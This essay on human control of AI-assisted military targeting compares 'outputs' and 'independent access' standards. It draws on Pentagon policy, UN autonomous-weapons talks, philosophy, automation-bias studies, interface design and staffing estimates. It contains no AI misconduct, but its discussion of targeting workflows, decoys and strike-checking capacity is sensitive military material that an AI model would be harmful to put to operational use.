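American policy comes nearer to the outputs position. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Forces must also test the systems under realistic conditions. All these requirements could be met even if the operator knew nothing about the target except what is on the screen.

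The directive applies to weapon systems, including those that cue possible targets to an operator. It is less clear whether it covers a planning platform such as Maven, which people use to choose targets for many different weapons. The 2023 version appears to still be in force, but its terms are in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

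Congress may add rules of its own. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on one set in July. In June, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described a provision that Senator Mark Kelly had added to the annual defence bill so that humans keep authority over lethal force. But a commander can have full authority over a strike and still have no means of finding out whether the building is a school.

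International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible future agreement. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by Aurel Sari, examines the group's description of such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system."

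This description depends on what a system is capable of, so it could cover a system even when an operator intervenes by approving every target, as in most machine-assisted targeting. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that a system's purpose and primary function make no difference, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Sari points out that the description could cover a loose network in which one program analyses a sensor's data and passes the result to a weapon. Software that is not a weapon could then count as part of one, and parties to Additional Protocol I might have to review whether it is lawful. Sari doubts that the wording settles whether the negotiators intended this.

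The group's wording on human judgment and control changed during the negotiations. A December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control." Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended applying "human" to both "judgment" and "control". By the last evening, Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", and the chair used the same order when he presented the adopted report. Because "human" no longer comes before "control", a government could read the new phrase as allowing some of the control to come from software limits.

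Another late change affects the dispute more directly. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained the day before the group adopted the report that he had amended a passage to ensure only that a system can be understood. He said it is difficult to ensure that someone has understood it. A force could meet the new standard with a well-documented machine whose operators had never learned how it fails.

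Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form control takes. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had also sought flexibility on human judgment.

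In November, the convention's review conference put off a decision on binding rules. Its members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but their proposal failed. The talks have not yet changed what an operator must know about a target.

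The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had supported the draft's requirements for human judgment and control, and for testing in realistic and varied environments. It went further by proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to allow the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other objects can stop being lawful targets. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries troops, but the troops may have got off by the time the missile arrives.

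The ICRC made this proposal for weapons that attack without an operator's approval, but it also helps to show when an operator can rely on a label. Once a machine has correctly identified a tank, the operator usually needs to know little else to judge whether it is a lawful target, apart from who is nearby. Correctly identifying a bus, a warehouse or a former barracks leaves most of that question open, and the answer can change within hours, so independent access is much more useful for these targets. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the ICRC's paper requires such access. The House bill would require it for all AI-generated targets outside missile defence, including tanks.

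### Judging a verdict or repeating it

Even if the law allows a commander to rely on a machine, doing so may still be wrong. The moral argument for access starts from the premise that a person who judges a claim must be able to reject it for a reason. An operator who has only a label and a score can only apply a threshold, and is therefore repeating the machine's verdict. If killing someone is permissible only when a person has judged that it is justified, that operator's approval isn't enough.

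Most people would accept the first part of this argument, with one qualification. An operator who knows only the score can still make a moral judgment by deciding how high it must be before a strike, which means weighing a family's life against the danger from a launcher. But that judgment covers a whole class of strikes, and someone could make it once, in an office, months before the launcher appeared. The claim that each killing needs its own judgment is more controversial, and most replies to the argument address that claim.

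Scott Robbins, a philosopher of technology, argues that people should delegate to machines only tasks whose outputs people can verify. When nobody can follow how a machine reached its answer, people can tell whether it is right only by checking the answer itself. Someone could in principle check the output "rocket launcher" by walking up to the truck, but there is no agreed fact against which to check "suspicious" or "a proportionate strike".

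This is a convincing reason not to let machines produce evaluative outputs, but a less convincing reason to check every label. Weather forecasts can be verified, but most people don't check them because the forecasters' public record is good enough. If "verifiable" means that developers can measure the error rate, Robbins's condition would let an operator rely on a well-tested launcher detector without checking its labels. If it means that the operator can verify a particular label before a particular strike, the condition requires access to the situation. The stricter reading seems right for a strike, because deaths caused by a wrong label can't be undone.

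Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned for limits on autonomous weapons, argues for a stricter standard, under which the person who starts an attack must be fully aware of the context and situation in the target area at that time. He says they must also be able to notice and respond to anything that has changed since the attack was planned, think actively about the attack, and have enough time to consider the target and a way to stop the attack quickly. Sharkey is particularly wary of systems in which a program picks the target and a person only approves it, because of automation bias.

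Read literally, Sharkey's standard would rule out much of modern warfare, because artillery crews fire at map coordinates beyond a hill and nobody has full awareness of a town. If "full" means "enough", the standard is more reasonable but leaves open how much awareness is enough. This objection does not apply to its demand for awareness at the time of the attack. Article 57 requires people to stop an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, and a commander looking only at a database record is unlikely to notice children arriving in the yard.

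### Witnesses and instruments

People rely on others for most of what they know, and they don't fault a judge for convicting on the evidence of witnesses. Philosophers call this knowledge from testimony. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought people should trust witnesses because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought people may trust what they are told unless they have a reason for doubt. Either view would permit an operator to believe a machine, but Hume's is safer to follow before a strike because it requires a track record. Targeting staff often can't establish one because they never learn whether the machine was right.

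A judge can also ask a witness how they know. A scout who reported a launcher can say that it was dark, or admit to having seen only the wheels. A label comes with no such account unless the interface supplies one. A language model could answer questions about the label, but its answer might be plausible and have little to do with how the detector worked.

Flying by instruments is a better comparison. In cloud, a pilot's inner ear can give the impression of level flight while the aircraft is turning and losing height. Pilots who trust their senses in cloud sometimes crash, so instructors train them to believe the instrument that shows the aircraft's position against the horizon. The inner ear is independent of that instrument, but it is so much less accurate that consulting it makes things worse. A person's own impression therefore does not always improve a decision. Airliner crews still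 check the main instrument, but they compare it with a standby instrument that has its own power supply instead of with their senses.

Testimony may be a poorer basis for moral conclusions than for factual ones. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that someone who accepts a moral claim on another person's word may hold a true belief without understanding why it is true. An officer can probably reasonably believe a machine about the type of a truck, but one who accepts its claim that the deaths of six people would be proportionate, and can't say why, lacks the understanding the decision requires. Outputs could therefore replace independent access for identifying the truck and still leave the officer unable to judge proportionality.

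The best reply to the access argument comes from existing practice. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how air forces choose targets, points out in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that pilots often strike from a target folder, after others have chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and fixed the coordinates. The pilot may release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without seeing the building, and the crew of a ship that launches cruise missiles sees even less. If meaningful human control required the last person in the chain to check the target, these attacks would have lacked it for decades. Ekelhof concludes that control lies in the whole targeting process and the many people involved.

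This defeats the claim that every operator must look for themselves. It gives much less support to the claim that a machine's output is enough, because the folder is useful only if somebody earlier in the process had independent evidence. A pilot can reasonably rely on an analyst who has studied the building for a month. But if the analyst only accepted a label, then the pilot who relies on the analyst, and the commander who relies on both, are depending on that label alone. Ekelhof's account therefore moves the demand for independent access from the operator to the organisation. At Minab, many people handled the target, but none of them took into account what was known about the school.

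### If the machine is more accurate

If a detector makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, requiring a human check could cause civilian deaths that relying on the machine would have prevented. It would be strange to call that the moral choice. Earlier experiments provide some support for this concern, since people working with a machine often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

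The harm a check can do depends on what the checkers are allowed to change. In a hypothetical case, a program examines 1,000 sites, half military and half civilian. It wrongly approves strikes on ten of the civilian sites and correctly rejects the other 490. Staff then review all its decisions. They stop six of the ten wrong strikes but approve strikes on 15 civilian sites that the program had rightly rejected. The force now hits 19 civilian sites instead of ten.

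If the staff may stop strikes but may not add any, the force hits only four civilian sites. Staff who are less accurate than the machine can still protect civilians, because their mistakes can only cause the force to hold its fire. But if they also stop 40 strikes on real launchers, some of those launchers may kill soldiers or people in a nearby town, and the staff would share the blame for those deaths. The argument from accuracy is therefore strongest in defence against attacks already under way, and fairly weak for a target that poses no immediate danger. The law is broadly consistent with this, since it imposes a duty to verify before attacking but no similar duty before declining to attack.

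The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky defend human judgment even where machines perform better. One possible reason to hold this view is that people may change their minds about how much harm to civilians is excessive. An army that left that question to a machine trained on past decisions would keep applying the old standard.

Another possible reason is mercy. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once had in his sights an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell didn't shoot because a man in that state was visibly a fellow creature. The label "enemy soldier" would have been accurate, but it would have left out what stopped Orwell from shooting. This is a reason to let people see the original picture even when the machine's output omits nothing that matters to the law. However,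 it supports access to raw evidence, not independent evidence, and it applies only when a person is close enough to see, or a camera is good enough to show, more than a shape.

### Control before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood holds that people can control a weapon through the limits they set before launching it. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that attacks only active military radars, within a ten-kilometre strip of desert, for two hours. Nobody approves or rubber-stamps the individual radars. The commander has already judged that anything the weapon could find there in those two hours would be a lawful target.

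On this view, the outputs and access positions are both wrong to look for control at the moment of approval. Good limits can also be safer than a tired person approving targets. But the commander still had to know that the strip of desert was empty of civilians, and presumably learned this from patrols, maps or reports that did not come from the weapon. The independent access came earlier and concerned an area instead of a target. Such limits are not available for the launcher behind the warehouses, because a boundary on a map cannot keep a family out of a yard in a town. Limits set in advance also go out of date. If a convoy of refugees crosses the desert in the second hour, the commander's judgment is now wrong, even though it was reasonable when made.

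### Measuring the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, who study how people work with automation, have tried to measure what a person contributes. They use entropy, a quantity that measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely results has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. Write Z for the final decision and M for the information that the machine has processed. The human share of responsibility is

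H(Z | M) / H(Z)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(Z | M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the machine's information. If that information is enough to predict the decision, the operator has contributed nothing.

In a simple example, a machine assesses 1,000 possible targets and recommends a strike on 500 and no strike on the rest. M is just this recommendation, and the operator always agrees with it. Before anyone sees the recommendation, a strike has a 50% chance, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the decision is certain, so H(Z | M) is 0. The operator's share is therefore 0 ÷ 1 = 0, even though the operator signed every order. The table gives the share for this operator and four others.

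| What the operator does | Human share |
|---|---|
| Always agrees with the machine | 0% |
| Checks every target with a scout, and overrules the machine on 50 strikes and 50 refusals | 47% |
| Overrules the machine on 50 strikes and 50 refusals picked at random | 47% |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 100% |
| Checks every target with a scout, and stops one strike, on a school | 1% |

The first row shows what is wrong with a nominal check. It makes precise the complaint of the officer who said that a human in the Lavender process had "zero added value", and a force could estimate it from its own records without asking anyone how carefully they had looked. Douer and Meyer tested the measure in laboratory experiments where people classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The shares it predicted closely followed both the influence people actually had and how responsible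 they felt. When the system was far better than the person, the share was small, whatever the person's formal role. Some people with poor ability relied on the better system less than they should have, and so took on too much responsibility, which made the results worse.

The other rows show why the share can't stand for moral responsibility. The operator who tosses a coin scores 100%, and the one who overrules at random scores the same as the one who sent a scout. The share measures whether the decision depended on the person, not whether the person had a good reason for it. The operator in the last row checked everything and saved a school full of children, but scores 1% because the machine was right in the other 999 cases. Douer and Meyer call this quantity causal responsibility, which is a fair name. But if a ministry adopted it as a target, a force could raise its operators' share by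 buying a worse detector.

A low share doesn't excuse anyone either. The operator who always agrees chose to do so, and could have refused to sign without seeing more. If superiors allowed 20 seconds per target, much of the blame moves to them, but the formula doesn't reflect that. Whoever accepted an error rate of one in ten for Lavender's markings shaped thousands of later decisions. Yet their share under the formula is also zero, because they made that choice once and a rule that never varies adds no uncertainty to the outcome.

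## What interface would each position require?

An operator who agrees with every recommendation may have little else on the screen to judge by. The outputs position and the access position would each replace that screen with a different one. The table compares the two new screens for the launcher behind the warehouses. The entries are invented, and the times are rough guesses.

| Screen | Element | In the launcher's case | Time it costs the operator |
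|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Alternative labels with probabilities | Launcher 81%, crane truck 14%, fuel tanker 5% | A few seconds |
| Outputs | Test conditions | 6,000 vehicles, clear daylight, no towns | A few seconds |
| Outputs | Age of the data | Image 14 days old, radio intercept 2 days old | A few seconds |
| Outputs | Warning for unfamiliar inputs | "Netting unlike any in the training images" | None until it appears |
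| Outputs | Abstention | "No label: too much haze" | None, but someone must identify the object another way |
| Access | Current image without markings | The yard this morning, with no yellow box | Half a minute or more |
| Access | The operator's own judgment, recorded first | "Probably a launcher, two people nearby" | 10 to 20 seconds |
| Access | Sources grouped by origin | Three reports, two of them from one satellite picture | A few seconds |
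| Access | A line to someone who can look again | A drone crew or a scout | Minutes to hours |

An operator could read the outputs screen in under half a minute. The access screen would take about a minute, and much longer whenever someone had to look again. Its unmarked image keeps the yellow box from influencing the operator, but a decoy could still fool them. The line to a drone crew or scout is the surest way to get independent evidence, but it is also the slowest part of the screen.

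Many of these elements could sit on the same screen. The test conditions look especially useful, and there is some evidence that future officers pay attention to them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it 8.5% of the time when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they had read that testing was still under way. Civilians of similar age and education changed their answers about equally often in both cases. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, whatever the description said, so the result shows only that cadets respond to such information.

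Grouping sources by origin may help less than its supporters hope. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested splitting an AI's advice by the type of data behind it. The format changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. The access screen itself should therefore probably count two reports from one picture as a single source.

### Answer first or evidence first

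The two screens conflict most over what the operator sees first. Showing the machine's answer with the evidence saves time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time two radiologists took to read a set of breast X-rays from 21 seconds to 13. The share of cancers they found fell by 7%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose by 28%. A targeting crew whose results changed in the same way would miss more launchers but mistakenly approve fewer trucks.

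Operators can make many more errors when the machine's answer is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of X-rays correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

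Marks on an image can have a similar effect. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 of these scans as unremarkable when the false marks were absent, but only 7 of 30 when they were shown. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. A yellow box is therefore probably most dangerous for new analysts.

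The access screen would have people decide before they see the AI's answers. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

| Measure | AI's answer shown with the image | AI's answer shown afterwards |
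|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that readers also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, on clearer findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, on clearer findings | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer made readers somewhat less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, and took no more time. With so few readers, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The order mattered little for findings that needed urgent treatment, which suggests experts may look carefully anyway when the stakes are high.

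People who had decided first hardly ever changed their minds, which is less favorable to the access position. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and those 70 were about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For the launcher, someone should look again when the analyst and the machine disagree, so the screen shouldn't leave that decision to the analyst.

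Physicians gained more from the same order in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*. They made the best diagnoses when the AI's advice came after they had made their own, and the worst with no advice. Those who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. The veterinary radiologists saw only the AI's scores and flags, which may be one reason they gained so little.

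Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that making people commit to a judgment first, or withholding information for a time, has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it cites a study in which three such methods failed when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people have often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, found that people relied too much on AI in hard decisions and after repeated use. Based on studies with pilots, Zhang suggests giving recommendations late in the decision.

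The West Point cadets all decided before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show whether that order helped them. In the easier rounds, where they could see enough to identify the aircraft, they followed only an estimated 8.3% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, but that figure probably includes trials in which the cadet already agreed with the advice. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so the cadets would otherwise have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of it.

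Another option is to keep the analyst's judgment and the machine's separate to the end. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. If h is each person's accuracy, m is the machine's, and their errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

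The first term covers cases where the first analyst and the machine are both right. The other terms cover disagreements that the second analyst settles correctly. If each analyst is right 80% of the time and the machine is right 90% of the time, the rule gives the right answer 92.8% of the time and needs the second analyst in 26% of cases.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to existing human and AI judgments from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and the detection of faked videos. On average, the rule was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse than those people, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI.

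Targeting needs a stricter rule, because a vote could approve a strike on a building that one analyst had correctly identified as a school. The force could hold the strike after any disagreement until new evidence arrived. In the example above, the analyst and the machine would both be wrong in only 2% of cases, or more if they tend to make the same errors.

### Warnings, gates and unopened links

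A warning gives the operator a reason for doubt but leaves the approve button working. A *gate* disables the button until someone supplies new evidence. Reports that commanders at Minab bypassed warnings about old data seem to call for a gate, but its value depends largely on what evidence it accepts. If it accepts any attachment, a hurried officer can attach the picture the machine has already used. The software should require evidence that is newer than the machine's, has a different origin and bears on the point in doubt. For a former barracks, this might be a recent report of who uses the building.

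The methods that Almansour and Tonguz tested flagged more than 80% of familiar images as unfamiliar. If each of those warnings closed a gate, a headquarters would soon give its staff standing permission to override it. Gates therefore suit conditions that software can check reliably, such as the date when someone last confirmed a building's use, while a middling score is better left as a warning. A gate also needs an emergency override that records who used it and why. Gates would not suit missile defence.

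Warnings can work if they are rare and come at the right moment. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed German radiologists who could choose to read scans with an AI system. The software showed an alert only after a radiologist had read a scan and found nothing suspicious, and only if the AI had rated the scan highly suspicious. It also marked the suspicious area.

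The alert appeared for only 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. They spent a median of 99 seconds on scans that the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on scans it didn't classify, so only a small number of cases took the extra time. In targeting, if the software has detected people in the yard, a similar alert could appear after an analyst approves a strike.

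Links to raw evidence are easy to build, so designers may be tempted to use them instead of showing the evidence itself. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Operators are therefore unlikely to follow a link to eight hours of drone video, but might follow one to the ten seconds around the detection. The access screen shows the picture without requiring a click.

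People can look at the right evidence and still miss what it shows, so the screen could also display a question that operators could answer only if they had taken in the picture, such as how many people are in the yard. Answering it might take ten seconds.

### Sending the doubtful cases for a full check

A force could use different screens for different targets, approving clear cases from the outputs screen and sending doubtful ones for a full check with the access screen and new evidence. A case would count as doubtful if the uncertainty outputs included a low score, an abstention or a warning about unfamiliar inputs. Old data would also trigger a full check, because the system may not give a low score when a database entry is outdated.

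The person making the full check should not start from the machine's best guesses. Xu and colleagues showed volunteers a language model's two most likely answers on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. The volunteers' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's first choice was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Volunteers who worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same imbalance.

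The German screening programme shows how such sorting can work at scale. The AI tagged 59% of the scans in its group as normal, and radiologists read those faster, taking a median of 16 seconds. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so their choice of scans could still explain part of the difference.

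A serious weakness of sorting by confidence is that nobody checks the machine's confident errors. The radiologists still read the scans tagged as normal, and they found 20 cancers among 154,891 of them. If the programme had skipped those scans, it would have missed all 20, or about 1% of the cancers found in the AI group. Confident errors could be more common against an enemy, who will try to make decoys that score well.

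The remedy is to check a random sample of the confident cases too. In a made-up example, a machine produces 1,000 detections. It is confident about 800, of which 40 are wrong, and doubtful about 200, of which 60 are wrong. Checking every doubtful case could catch all 60 errors there but would miss the 40 confident ones. Checking a random 10% of the confident cases would catch about four of those.

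This sample stops few errors, but the force can use it to estimate how many it is missing. Four errors in 80 checks would suggest an error rate of 5%, although the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 12%. The sample can also reveal a new trick. If the enemy puts out 20 convincing decoys, there is an 88% chance that the sample will include at least one. A check can protect people at the sampled site only if it happens before the strike.

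A force could also let the results adjust how much it checks. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, present a method for this. An expert reviews every case whose confidence is below a threshold, τ, and each remaining case with a small probability, γ. The user chooses α, the share of the machine's errors that may escape review, and a step size, η. After each error that the expert finds, the threshold changes:

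- If the error was below the threshold, τ falls by ηα.
- If a random check found the error above the threshold, τ rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.

The formula divides by γ because each error in a small sample represents many that nobody looked at. With γ = 5%, α = 10% and η = 0.01, a low-confidence error lowers the threshold by 0.001, while a confident error raises it by 0.17. If that raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.97, experts would review nearly everything for a while.

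Gibbs and colleagues proved that the share of errors escaping review differs from the target α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of errors the machine makes. This holds even if an opponent adapts to the checks. With the values above, the machine would have to make 2,400 errors before this bound fell to five percentage points. If it is wrong once in 20 detections, that would take 48,000 detections. Because the guarantee covers the share of errors that escape rather than their number, 100 errors could still escape if the machine makes 1,000.

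The proof assumes that the expert always recognises an error. If a decoy fools both the machine and the analyst, the method counts the machine's confident error as a success. The random checks therefore need independent evidence, even though they cover the cases that seem least to need a second look.

### Testing the screens with planted errors

People who check a machine's high-confidence detections will usually find nothing wrong and may stop looking closely. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) describes the job of being a machine's failsafe as dull and time-consuming.

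Airports have the same problem, because few bags contain a weapon. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many airports add pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to some of the X-rays that their security officers inspect. Many countries require this method, which also identifies officers who detect too few threats. Some images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

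A force could test its targeting screens in much the same way. It would take past cases where it knows the truth, plant errors in some of them, and count how many its crews catch at their normal pace. The errors should include some that a careful reader of the outputs screen could not catch.

| Planted error | Clue on the outputs screen | Clue on the access screen |
|---|---|---|
| A crane truck labelled as a launcher at 60% | The low score | The image |
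| The same truck labelled at 97% | Probably none | The image |
| A school listed as a barracks in an old entry | The age of the data | The current image |
| An inflatable launcher | Probably none | None until someone looks again |
| Two reports from one wrong picture | None | The list of origins |

Medical researchers already run similar tests. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step for 84.0% of breast-imaging cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Accuracy fell significantly among residents early in their training but stayed stable among advanced ones. A targeting test should likewise report results separately for new and experienced analysts.

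The score has to include the correct targets that crews refuse, or a crew that refused everything would look perfect. Some crews should also work from the same evidence without machine output. If they miss an error too, the evidence may be hard to read. Operators' own reports of confidence are a poor measure. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when residents changed only their confidence after seeing an AI's output, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI over their first judgment.

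Such a test would need about 80 planted errors per screen to show reliably that crews catch 80% of errors with one screen and 60% with another, and more if a few operators handled most of the errors. If one target in 20 contained an error, each screen would need about 1,600 targets. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but also make crews more alert than they are in ordinary work. A force could run the test on a copy of the system so that no planted target could reach a unit with weapons.

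## What sensors, staff and communications would each position require?

The access screen needs a satellite or drone to take a current image of the yard, a link to carry it to headquarters, and someone with the skill and time to read it. The outputs screen needs testers to have measured the model's errors in similar conditions and staff to keep the databases up to date. Desk time is the easiest of these requirements to calculate.

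### Hours at a desk

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. The table shows how many analysts each kind of check would need if analysts worked 12-hour shifts and did no other work.

| Check on each target | 1,000 targets in a day | 342 targets in a day |
|---|---|---|
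| 20 seconds, as one officer reported for Lavender | 5.6 hours, 1 analyst | 1.9 hours, 1 analyst |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours, 42 analysts | 171 hours, 15 analysts |
| 30 minutes each by two analysts working separately | 1,000 hours, 84 analysts | 342 hours, 29 analysts |

Analysts cannot study images well for 12 hours without a break. If each analyst has eight useful hours in a shift, having two reviewers check each of 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts. The force would also need analysts trained on each kind of sensor.

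These numbers are still small compared with the labour that software has reportedly saved. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) claims that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the 2003 cell of more than 2,000. Adding 84 reviewers would bring the corps' 20 people to 104, about a twentieth of the old cell.

The comparison is decent evidence that software can save a great deal of work in sorting and passing on information, but it is no evidence that 20 people can check targets as well as 2,000 did. It includes no count of wrong targets, and the corps' leaders judged progress by targeting efficiency. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, with no civilians living nearby. The figure of 20 also leaves out the people who collected the imagery and the staff of at least 21 companies that worked on the software.

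Checking every decision at the pace the army wants would eliminate the staff savings. According to Probasco, army leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. In a cell of 20, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. C4ISRNET reported that the corps had already cut one step, a "target pass", to under a minute. Two half-hour checks on every decision would occupy 1,000 reviewers at a time, or 2,000 people working 12-hour shifts around the clock, about as many as in 2003. If the force checked only the targets it meant to strike, and those were one in ten, it would need 200.

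### Fresh evidence and the links to carry it

Reviewers also need pictures to review, but these often already exist. CSIS reports that in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. For a fixed site in a country that satellites photograph regularly, a force may lack people to examine the pictures more than it lacks sensors.

Other targets need a new look, which takes far more resources. Suppose a force wants a drone to watch each of 1,000 sites for half an hour, and each drone needs an hour to reach the next site. That takes 1,500 flying hours, or 75 drones each flying 20 hours in one day. On the first day of a war, the enemy's air defences would probably shoot many of them down. Satellites avoid this problem and can photograph several sites at once, but they pass over on a fixed schedule, and clouds can hide the ground from their cameras.

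Human sources are the hardest to increase quickly. An intelligence service may need years to recruit someone who can walk past a warehouse in another country, and that person risks execution. A force that wants ground reports during a war has to start collecting them long before the war starts. Some outside evidence is easy to get, such as the website of the school in Minab, but public sources cover schools and shops much better than they cover trucks.

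The evidence then has to be sent over a communications link. The next table assumes a link that carries 10 megabits a second, video that uses half of that, and a black-and-white satellite image of one square kilometre in which each pixel is 30 centimetres across and takes up one byte.

| What the force sends | Time for one target | Time for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| A label, score and dates | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a second |
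| Ten seconds of video around the detection | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| A satellite image | 9 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| Half an hour of video | 15 minutes | 250 hours |

A large headquarters has good enough links that bandwidth would rarely stop its staff from opening an image. A ship or a forward unit under jamming may have much worse links, which gives the outputs position an advantage there, since a label gets through when a picture can't. Sending short clips and cropped images would keep some of that advantage.

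### What reliable outputs cost

The outputs position moves much of the work to before the strike. Testers first have to find out how often the model is wrong in each kind of weather, light and terrain. To estimate an error rate of about p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, they need roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

labelled examples. For an error rate of about 5%, give or take two percentage points, n is 456. If the force distinguishes three kinds of weather, two of light and four of terrain, it has 24 combinations and needs about 11,000 examples for each sensor. Somebody must know what each object really was. In a training area, testers can walk up to it. In enemy territory they may have only the image the model has already searched, and a label based on that image will repeat any mistake the image causes.

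A tested model can still get worse. Soldiers told Probasco that they noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and that the developers worked with them to improve it. The corps ran on a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, and a contractor, ECS Federal, brought in software companies and sometimes removed them. That cycle is very fast for military purchasing, but it is more than twice as long as the 38 days in which American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran. Someone therefore needs the authority to withdraw a failing model between cycles, and commanders need a way to work without it.

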